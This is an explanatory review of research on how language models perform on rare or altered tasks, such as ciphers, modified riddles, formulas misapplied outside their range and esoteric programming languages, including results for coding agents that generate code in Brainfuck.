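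| Steps | Final answer | Likely words | Unlikely words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 19 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 |

GPT-4 often reached the right answer for likely words despite faulty steps. For unlikely words, it got all the letters right 21 times but then wrote a different answer in 14 of those cases.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) tested whether training for step-by-step reasoning removes these effects by repeating part of the original study on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The model was still more accurate when the correct output was more probable. Its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

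In o1-preview, the effect of task frequency on accuracy had mostly disappeared. The model scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters. Scores that high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the sentences encoded in a shift cipher were less likely, it decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where accuracy was equal.

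Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), which tested a prompting method on tasks that included the same cipher at all 25 shifts. With a short instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, decoded 98.4% of 625 words at its highest effort setting, which leaves little room for it to do better on common shifts than on rare ones. However, the test used only likely words, so it can't show whether output probability still affected accuracy.

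In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) directly measured models' preference for particular shifts. They gave three small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence about the shift, so an unbiased model would give each of the 26 options (including no shift) the same probability. All three models clearly favoured some shifts over others, but each had its own pattern of preferences, so the frequency of shifts in web text probably doesn't fully explain them.

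### Rare words in familiar constructions

Models handle rare material in a common task better than they handle a rare task. Evidence comes from BLiMP, which tests English grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 grammatical contrasts in the BLiMP test with words from three frequency ranges. Words in the rarest range occur less than about once in six million words. The seven base models tested, including two from the Gemma 4 family, gave sentences with rare words much lower probabilities, but their accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with the rarest words than with common ones.

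Performance fell most where the answer depends on knowledge of a particular word. To reject "All fitters are toiled by most laymen", a model must have learned that "toil" takes no object. Performance fell little when models had to choose between "this" and "these" before an unfamiliar noun, which requires only the noun's ending. Models can therefore apply a rule learned from common words to rare ones when the task requires only that rule.

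### How correlations can mislead

The cipher and sorting experiments compare tasks that happen to differ in how often they appear in training text. The common tasks may also be simpler, come with clearer explanations or resemble other things in the training text. A model might, for instance, need only a few examples to learn a new programming language whose syntax is close to Python's. Statistical controls help only with the differences that researchers have measured.

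Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, 2026) studied the problem in artificial languages, where they could count everything exactly. Each language came from an automaton, a simple machine that moves at random between states and writes a symbol at each move. A task is learning to predict one symbol, or what follows one state.

They compared two ways of relating frequency to learning. In the first, they drew text from many automata, counted how often a symbol happened to occur, trained a small network on each text and looked for a correlation. In the second, they intervened: they made each automaton produce text with a chosen number of occurrences. The two methods average the network's error over automata A with different weights:

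- correlation: Σ P(A | count = n) × error(A, n)
- intervention: Σ P(A) × error(A, n)

The correlational and interventional averages can move in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the automata are easy to learn, with an error of 0.10 when the symbol is rare and 0.05 when it is common. The other half are hard, with errors of 0.50 and 0.40, so more examples reduce the error in both groups. Suppose also that easy automata produce 90% of the texts in which the symbol is rare and 10% of those in which it is common. The correlational average then rises from 0.14 to 0.365 as the symbol becomes more common, as if more examples increased the error. Under the intervention, both groups count equally at every frequency, and the average falls from 0.30 to 0.225.

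Something similar happened in the experiment, which used random automata with 50 states. When a symbol's frequency was set directly, errors on it fell as it became more frequent. In the correlational data, errors rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times and then fell, because the automata that naturally produced it less often were easier to learn.

The networks were small and the languages artificial, so the size of this bias in natural text is unknown. The study doesn't disprove the frequency effects in ciphers, and confounding could hide a real effect as easily as create a false one. But only an intervention can show how much a model's performance would change if the training text contained more examples and nothing else changed. This means training new language models, so most such experiments use small ones.

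### Adding rare constructions to the training text

Even large models fail on some grammatical contrasts in BLiMP. One is between "Only the guests Anna invited ever danced" and "The guests only Anna invited ever danced". The first is grammatical because "only" governs the part of the sentence that contains "ever". In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) asked whether such failures come from the models' design or from a lack of examples.

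Researchers trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine contrasts on which it scored lowest, all below 50%. For each contrast, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the text with synthetic documents that contained about 3,000 examples of the construction being tested. As a control, they trained another model with the same amount of synthetic text that didn't target any construction.

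Accuracy improved on eight of the nine contrasts. On the one with "only" and "ever", it rose from 20.9% to 69.4%, while the control model scored 17.0%. Another contrast separates "It's herself that Maria blamed" from the ungrammatical "It's herself that blamed Maria". Accuracy on this one rose from 37.2% to 78.9%, and about 30 examples were enough to reach 72.3%. Llama 3 70B, a far larger model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 49.6%.

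Two of the eight contrasts that improved still stayed below 50%, and more examples did not always give better results. The ninth contrast stayed below 50% at every number of examples tested. It requires a model to match "themselves" to a distant noun when another noun is closer, as in "The sisters who admired Clara taught themselves". The researchers suggest that it might need many more examples. The synthetic sentences also followed the same syntactic templates as the test, so part of the gain may come from practice with those templates.

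### Capacity and interference

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) investigated why larger models can learn from rarer examples. They invented two tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain and inserted examples into the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each example consisted of two tokens from a set of 100 and a label. In one task, the label depended on a hidden ordering of the tokens. The other was modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Training included half of the 10,000 possible examples, so the researchers could use the other half to test whether the models had learned the rule.

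The researchers varied the frequency from about 1,000 examples in every batch of training text to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. On modular addition, only the larger models learned to solve unseen examples, and only at higher frequencies.

Part of the proposed explanation is that networks have limited capacity. In a simplified mathematical model, a network has room for N features, which are internal quantities that help with its tasks. A feature's value is how often its task appears multiplied by how much the feature reduces error on that task. Training to the lowest possible average error keeps only the N most valuable features.

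Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each has four features that reduce its error by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Averaged over all the data, the common task's features reduce error by 3.6, 1.8, 0.9 and 0.45, while the rare task's best feature reduces it by only 0.4. A network with room for four features therefore learns only the common task's features. More data in the same proportions would not change this. The network would start to learn the rare task if it had room for a fifth feature, or if the rare task made up more of the data. At 15% of the data, the rare task's best feature would reduce average error by 0.6 and would replace the common task's weakest, which would then reduce it by 0.425.

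Training on other tasks also interferes with learning a rare one. When a batch includes examples of the rare task, training adjusts the weights to suit them. Adjustments from the next batches, which have no such examples, may undo that progress before the task appears again. A large network soon has little error left to correct on common tasks, so the adjustments for those tasks become small and undo less of what it learned about the rare one.

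To test this, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of rare examples fixed but presented them either a few at a time or in larger groups with long gaps. In the simplified setting, small networks lost nearly all their gains during the gaps, while large ones retained enough to build on. The language models also performed worse when the gaps were long.

They also measured how much the weight changes from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that mattered for the rare task, where 0 means no overlap and 1 or −1 means complete overlap. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was very close to 0, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text was constantly disturbing what that model had learned about the task.

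The capacity a task needs depends on more than how often it appears in training text. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses contexts in which several next tokens are equally likely. In its simplified model, a context with k possible next tokens takes about k times as much capacity to store as a context with one. The ambiguous context also takes longer to learn, because each next token appears less often. By this account, a rare task with one correct next token at each step should be easier to learn than an equally rare task with many acceptable ones.

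Huang and colleagues tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, on tasks far simpler than converting a knitting pattern, so their results give no estimate of how many examples a leading model would need for that kind of task. The results do suggest that adding examples of a rare task may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model.

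## Altered versions of well-known problems

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A language model may still reply that Friday is the horse.

The model has given the solution to a more familiar problem. That solution is common in training text, and models also favor common text when they decode ciphers. But a rare cipher takes about as much work to decode as a common one, whereas an altered riddle is often much easier to solve than the original.

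### What a matched pair can show

Researchers test for this failure by giving a model a famous problem and an altered version of it. A model that fails only the altered version may have applied the old solution, but the change might also have made the problem harder or ambiguous, or the model might have treated the change as a typo. The wrong answer can help identify the cause. For example, if the original riddle's solution is a horse called Friday, a model that mentions the horse in its answer to the altered version has applied the old solution, whereas miscounting the days is some other mistake.

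A model that fails an altered problem may still be able to reason about it. For example, a model that can count three days forward from Friday may use the wrong method because it treats the question as a trick. It may use the right method when it can reason at greater length. To show that the model can't solve the problem, a test would have to show that it fails under those better conditions too.

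Earlier tests of this kind, known as counterfactual tasks, changed a rule of a standard task. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes addition in base 8, where a column carries at 8 instead of 10. In base 8, 14 + 57 is 73, but a model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic answers 71. Other early studies gave models classic psychological tests of judgement, on which GPT-3.5 made some of the same errors as people. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated such tests on the latest models in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* and found that the models no longer made those errors. They suggest that the models may now recognise the tests, which is a reason to keep writing new alterations.

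### Riddle riddles

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. They call the results "riddle riddles". In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which works because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there are four people. In another original, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away because nobody tied the other end of the rope. In the altered version, the food is 3 metres away.

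Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving 5,400 responses. The prompt called for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded each answer and labelled it as either a literal reading of the question or an attempt to find a trick. Its grades agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 240. One hundred adults recruited at Princeton University also answered six of the questions each, on paper.

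On average, the models correctly answered 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles than on the originals. The last column of the table gives the share of original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
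| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. People's errors were less uniform. On the original riddles, 57.6% of their errors came from taking the question too literally.

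To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle, asked it to continue the text exactly, and scored how closely the continuation matched the real text. A rise of one standard deviation in this score multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on its altered version. That would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to about 59% on the original and lower it to about 43% on the altered version. If the riddles with higher scores were just easier to understand, models would probably do better on both versions, so the opposite effects point to recall of the old solution.

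This is a correlation, and a model that has memorized a riddle can still answer the altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost 10 points on the altered versions, compared with 63 for Opus.

The study's most important limitation is that no model ran with extended reasoning. A one-sentence explanation also leaves little room to check an answer, so the results describe quick replies.

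Several altered riddles also have more than one good answer. In the tested version of the cowboy riddle, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. His horse could still be called Sunday, and the main scoring accepts that answer. "It belongs to you but no one else uses it" could describe a toothbrush or many other things. The models also did worse on the altered riddles under stricter scoring, which accepted only one intended answer per question, so the gap was not a result of generous marking.

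The comparison with people is somewhat uneven because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no famous solution to misapply. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals well. Expecting a trick is also reasonable when a question sounds like a riddle and ends with "How is this possible?" Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be sensible statistical inference, but reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick.

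### Phantom recall

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean a memorized solution that no longer fits the puzzle. They build on a 2024 study by Sean Williams and James Huckle, who found that variations on familiar puzzles easily mislead models. *PHANTOM RECALL* tests eleven models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions.

In one of the original problems, three ants start at the corners of a triangle. Each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't meet head-on. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction".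 The wording is strange enough that some people might read it that way too.

The leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. On the altered ones, each company's reasoning model did better than its comparison model:

- OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% and GPT-4o solved 29.5%.
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 48.3%.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 46.3%.

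Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. Their scores rose by 5 to 10 points when the prompt told them to reread the question and not to use memorized solutions or unstated assumptions.

The researchers also looked for where the open models' reasoning went wrong. They split 50 written solutions into steps, each with a premise and a conclusion. A step could fail because the conclusion did not follow from a correct premise, or because the premise was wrong. Roughly half the steps were sound, and 25–35% failed in one of these two ways. The most common faults in the premises were too little evidence for the conclusion and assumptions the puzzle did not support. GPT-4o did the sorting and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time. The figures count steps rather than answers, so they don't show how many wrong answers repeated the famous solution.

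Some of the expected answers are doubtful. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the well-known version, the lions haven't eaten for three years and are dead. Models from all three companies said that three days without food would leave the lions dead or harmless, which is false and looks like a clear case of phantom recall. But the answer key lists the room with the fire as the safest, which isn't obvious. The scores therefore probably understate how well the models reasoned, though the models did make real errors in the examples.

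### Familiar formulas outside their range

A misleading pattern can also come from general advice rather than one famous text. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, includes a category of questions about errands within walking distance that require bringing an object, such as a car that needs washing. Models averaged 40% on these questions. Walking is good advice for most short trips, and the models applied it here too.

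In science, a formula that works under ordinary conditions can play the same role. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tested this with 72 physical relationships, mostly from atmospheric science. One is the warming effect, or forcing, of extra carbon dioxide. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, the forcing in watts per square metre is

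5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

For small increases, this is almost equal to the simpler 5.35 × (C − C₀)/C₀. From 280 to 285 parts per million, both formulas give about 0.095. For a doubling to 560, the simple formula gives 5.35, but the correct one gives 3.71.

Each problem has four versions. In the first, the familiar formula holds. In the second, a changed condition makes it fail. The third adds a sentence to the second that states the correct formula, and the fourth instead adds only a warning that the usual treatment does not apply. Comparing a model's answers across the versions helps to show whether it misses the change or can't produce the right formula.

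Nine open models, seven of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, were 13 to 57 percentage points less accurate when the familiar formula failed. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong answers were within 2% of the value the formula gives. Misapplying the formula therefore explains a large share of the errors, but in many cases not most of them.

In a separate experiment, Ran and colleagues tested whether any change to a problem would lower accuracy equally. They altered textbook problems either in a detail that left the usual method valid or in a way that made it fail. Accuracy fell by 12.7 points more when the change made the usual method fail.

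Warning the models recovered at most 8.4 points, while giving them the correct formula closed most of the gap. On 17 of the relationships, DeepSeek V4 Flash without extended reasoning solved 23% of the problems unaided, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula.

Noticing that the standard formula failed was often not enough to solve the problem. When asked whether the formula held, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered no for 32% of the problems where it failed and 6% of those where it worked. On the problems where the formula failed, 53% of the wrong answers matched the formula's value when the model had answered no, and 52% when it had answered yes. Unlike the cowboy riddle, where ignoring the trick gives the answer, these problems also require a replacement formula, and the model may fall back on the familiar one because it can't recall another.

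### Results with reasoning switched on

Tests from early 2025 gave little evidence that longer reasoning would help. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered 158 simple puzzles and school problems in Chinese. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on the originals and 30% on the altered versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27% on the altered versions without extended reasoning and 25% with it. Part of the drop came from a different kind of failure, because 32 of the altered problems had no solution.

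Yan and colleagues also tested whether the models were silently correcting what they took for typing errors. They told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and to follow the literal wording. o1's score on the altered versions rose to 41%, but the average gap across all the models shrank only from 52 to 47 points, so treating the changes as typing errors can explain only part of the effect.

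Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that turning on reasoning often lowered models' scores on altered puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73% to 53% and Qwen3-32B from 68% to 37%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 66%. In one puzzle, based on Fibonacci's problem about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual Fibonacci sequence.

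The models' reasoning often included the change early on but later dropped it. Jang and colleagues used another model to pick out replies whose early reasoning reflected the altered conditions. Even among these, turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the puzzles from 74% to 38%. Stopping the reasoning at 2,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but cut its score on the originals from 73% to 29%. The puzzle results rest on only ten underlying puzzles, so a few hard ones could have a large effect.

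Newer models have had better results. In June 2026 Avena and colleagues tested eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning on 20 probability problems designed to mislead intuition. Reasoning generally helped, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning on had the highest score, 84%.

One of their problems reverses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep that the contestant wants. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens another door with a sheep behind it and reveals the ordinary one. The host was certain to reveal that sheep if the contestant had picked the valuable one, had an even chance of doing so if the contestant had picked the car, and could not have done so otherwise. The odds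 are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of staying, but several models gave the classic advice to switch. Avena and colleagues also report a drop of over 20% on reworded paradoxes, but most of those keep the original structure, so the drop mainly reflects failure to recognise a familiar problem rather than misuse of its solution.

Ran and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the effect of extended reasoning depended on the model. In three of the smaller open models, it widened the gap between problems where the familiar formula worked and those where it failed. In Gemma 4 31B, it narrowed the gap from 28 points to 13.

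They also tested leading models on 46 altered textbook problems. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 56.5%, 13 points lower than on the unaltered originals. GPT-5.5 solved 78.3%, about the same as on the originals, so its errors probably reflect general difficulty more than the alterations. With extended reasoning, both models scored between 97% and 99%, so DeepSeek's errors without it were not evidence that it couldn't solve these problems.

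## Programming languages and games that models have not met before

A model that fails an altered riddle may have recalled the solution to the famous original. Researchers have also tested models on tasks that offer little or nothing to recall. Some chose puzzles or programming languages that few people write about, and others invented languages and games. Models scored very badly on many of these tests in 2025 and early 2026. Newer models and agents that could run code or keep their earlier reasoning later did far better on some of them.

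### A common puzzle and a rarer one

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reports that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. One of its puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another is River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

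Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it made about 100 correct moves before its first error. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, making its first error after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the model's training data probably included few of them.

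This fits the results on rare ciphers, but the team didn't count how often either puzzle appears. The puzzles also need different methods. A short repeating pattern gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires trying combinations and backing out of those that break a rule, so the number of moves is a poor guide to which puzzle is harder.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out a more basic fault in the Apple team's test, which included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross when the boat holds three people. More generally, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. The Apple team counted every reply to the impossible puzzles as a failure, so a model that correctly said they had no solution would still have failed.

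The *Comment* also calculates the chance of a perfect long answer when the grader allows no corrections. If each token is right with probability p, a solution of T tokens is perfect with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, this is about 37% when p is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when p is 0.999. Solutions for the largest towers would not fit in a reply, because fifteen disks take 32,767 moves and the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, or fewer than two per move.

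These objections explain only some of the failures. Models began to fail at eight disks, whose 255 moves fit easily within the limit. Small slips could account for that, since at ten tokens per move and 99.9% accuracy per token, only about 8% of solutions would be perfect. Giving the models the algorithm did not help, which suggests that they had more trouble carrying out the steps than finding the method. But neither slips nor impossible puzzles easily explain an early error in an 11-move crossing puzzle that has a solution.

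### Languages generated at random

Researchers can generate new puzzles instead of guessing how common existing ones are. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) did this with very simple artificial languages in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*. They first posted the paper in January 2025 and later added GPT-5, which came out that August.

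Each language is a set of strings made from the letters a, b and c. A machine with three states reads a string one letter at a time, and each letter moves it to a state. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the string belongs to the language. There are 78,786 such machines, and the researchers picked among them at random to avoid favouring the ones that textbooks discuss.

In one task, the model received 30 valid strings of ten letters and had to complete a new one from its first five letters. In the other, each letter of a string came with a label, 1 if the string up to that point was valid and 0 if not, and the model had to supply the last label. Suppose the valid strings are those with an even number of a's. The model might see

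a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a

and should answer 1, because the string now contains four a's.

The researchers compared the models with n-gram predictors, which do no reasoning. An n-gram predictor takes the last few symbols, finds where the same sequence occurred earlier and predicts whatever followed it. Here the last two symbols are "0a", which occurred once before, followed by 1, so the predictor outputs 1 without counting anything.

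All the language models did worse than a predictor that looks at only the last three symbols. On the completion task, the predictor scored 89.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.8% and GPT-5 scored 77.9%. On the labelling task, the predictor scored 91.1%, the best language model (the small Qwen2.5-7B) scored 88.7% and GPT-5 scored 83.6%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language, though one of their own control experiments complicates this conclusion. When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the labels and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 scored 96.7%. A brute-force program that checks every possible machine gets the same score, so GPT-5 could hardly have done better. Its main difficulty on this task was apparently working out what kind of problem it faced. The n-gram predictor did not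 have this difficulty because its designers had already chosen which kind of pattern it would use.

The same explanation did not help on the completion task, where GPT-5's score fell to 66.0%. Describing the machine as a house with portals between its rooms raised the score to 87.5%, still slightly below the three-symbol predictor's. These scores come from tests on only 30 languages, so they are uncertain by about six points either way.

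### Ordinary problems in rare programming languages

Programming allows a cleaner comparison because the same problem can be solved in a common language and in a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Models must solve them in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented as jokes or experiments and almost nobody uses for work. Sharma and Chopra released the test in March 2026 and revised it in May.

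GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has about 685,000 public repositories tagged as Python. It has 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace, 86 for Befunge-98, 25 for Unlambda and 11 for Shakespeare, so Python has between 340 and 60,000 times as many as each of these languages.

Brainfuck has eight commands and no words. Its memory is a row of cells that all start at zero, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and `,` and `.` read and print a character. Square brackets repeat the commands between them until the current cell is zero. This line prints the letter H:

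`++++++++[>+++++++++<-]>.`

The program puts 8 in the first cell. The loop then runs eight times, each time adding 9 to the second cell and subtracting 1 from the first. That leaves 72, the code for H, in the second cell, and the last two commands move to that cell and print the letter. In Python the whole program is `print("H")`.

Nothing in Brainfuck has a name, so the programmer must remember what each memory cell holds and where the pointer is. One missing `>` can make every later step act on the wrong cell. Even adding two numbers is laborious, because the program reads them one character at a time and must turn the sum back into digits.

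Sharma and Chopra gave five models the documentation for each language and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed all six of its tests. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than five from the documentation alone. Adding three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 got the highest score, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 when it could see the results of running its program and revise it up to five times. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels in any of the five esoteric languages.

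The kind of error varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of GPT-5.4's programs were valid, but many gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, including Whitespace, 70–100% of its programs were invalid. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to the scarcity of training examples. With enough examples, they argue, a model learns to write valid code but still fails to express the algorithm. But by their count, Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation. Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and the models kept adding visible characters.

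The 89-point gap between Python and the best esoteric score also reflects both the rarity of these languages and the fact that their inventors made them hard to use on purpose. Few human programmers could sort a list in Brainfuck without running the program many times. The test shows that skill in Python does not carry over directly, but not how much of the loss comes from rarity.

### Agents that can run what they write

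The results changed greatly when the models worked as agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up from June, used the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 problems of a language in one session. It could edit files, keep them between problems and run programs any number of times. It could submit three solutions per problem and was told only how many hidden tests each one passed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

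| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

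The same six agents all scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python. Agents with similar results on familiar work therefore differed widely in how well they could adapt. The high scores in Whitespace, where no model had solved anything without an agent's tools, suggest that the language's rarity was not the main obstacle.

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming. For example, a Python function can generate the Brainfuck that adds one cell to another. The agent names the cells, and Python calculates how far to move the pointer. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator, though nothing in the prompt had suggested doing so, and the resulting 24,500 characters of Brainfuck passed all six tests.

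To find out how much the technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues told the top two agents to write Brainfuck directly instead of generating it with Python. Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The technique also worked with other languages. With generators in JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With generators in Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

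GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems from documentation alone, 5 with five rounds of feedback, 29 as an agent writing Brainfuck directly and 79 when it could generate the code. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so the gaps between these scores are only a rough measure of what each kind of help contributes.

### Why advice did not help and code did

To test whether the weaker agents just hadn't thought of generating the code, Sharma and colleagues added written advice to the prompt, based mainly on what Opus 4.6 had done. The advice was to write a generator, build reusable parts, test them locally, and regenerate faulty code instead of patching it. In another condition, the agents also received a small library of working Python code that could assign cells, do arithmetic and print numbers, but contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems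 each agent solved.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, because an agent that followed it still had to build the parts. A function for printing a number in Brainfuck must itself produce correct Brainfuck, which these agents could not do reliably. With the library, they mostly had to combine Python functions, a task with far more precedents than writing Brainfuck. Haiku 4.5 could not do even that, so ready-made code is not enough for every model.

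The benefit of feedback from running code also depended on the model. When the researchers raised the number of times an agent could run code on each problem, from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 solved more problems in both languages. Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used.

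The study by Sharma and colleagues is better evidence about rare tasks than about new ones. They do not claim that these languages were absent from the training data. Brainfuck in particular has tutorials, thousands of public programs and code generators, which the strongest models may have been trained on.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. Players therefore have to work out the goal, whereas a programmer using Brainfuck at least knows what the program should do.

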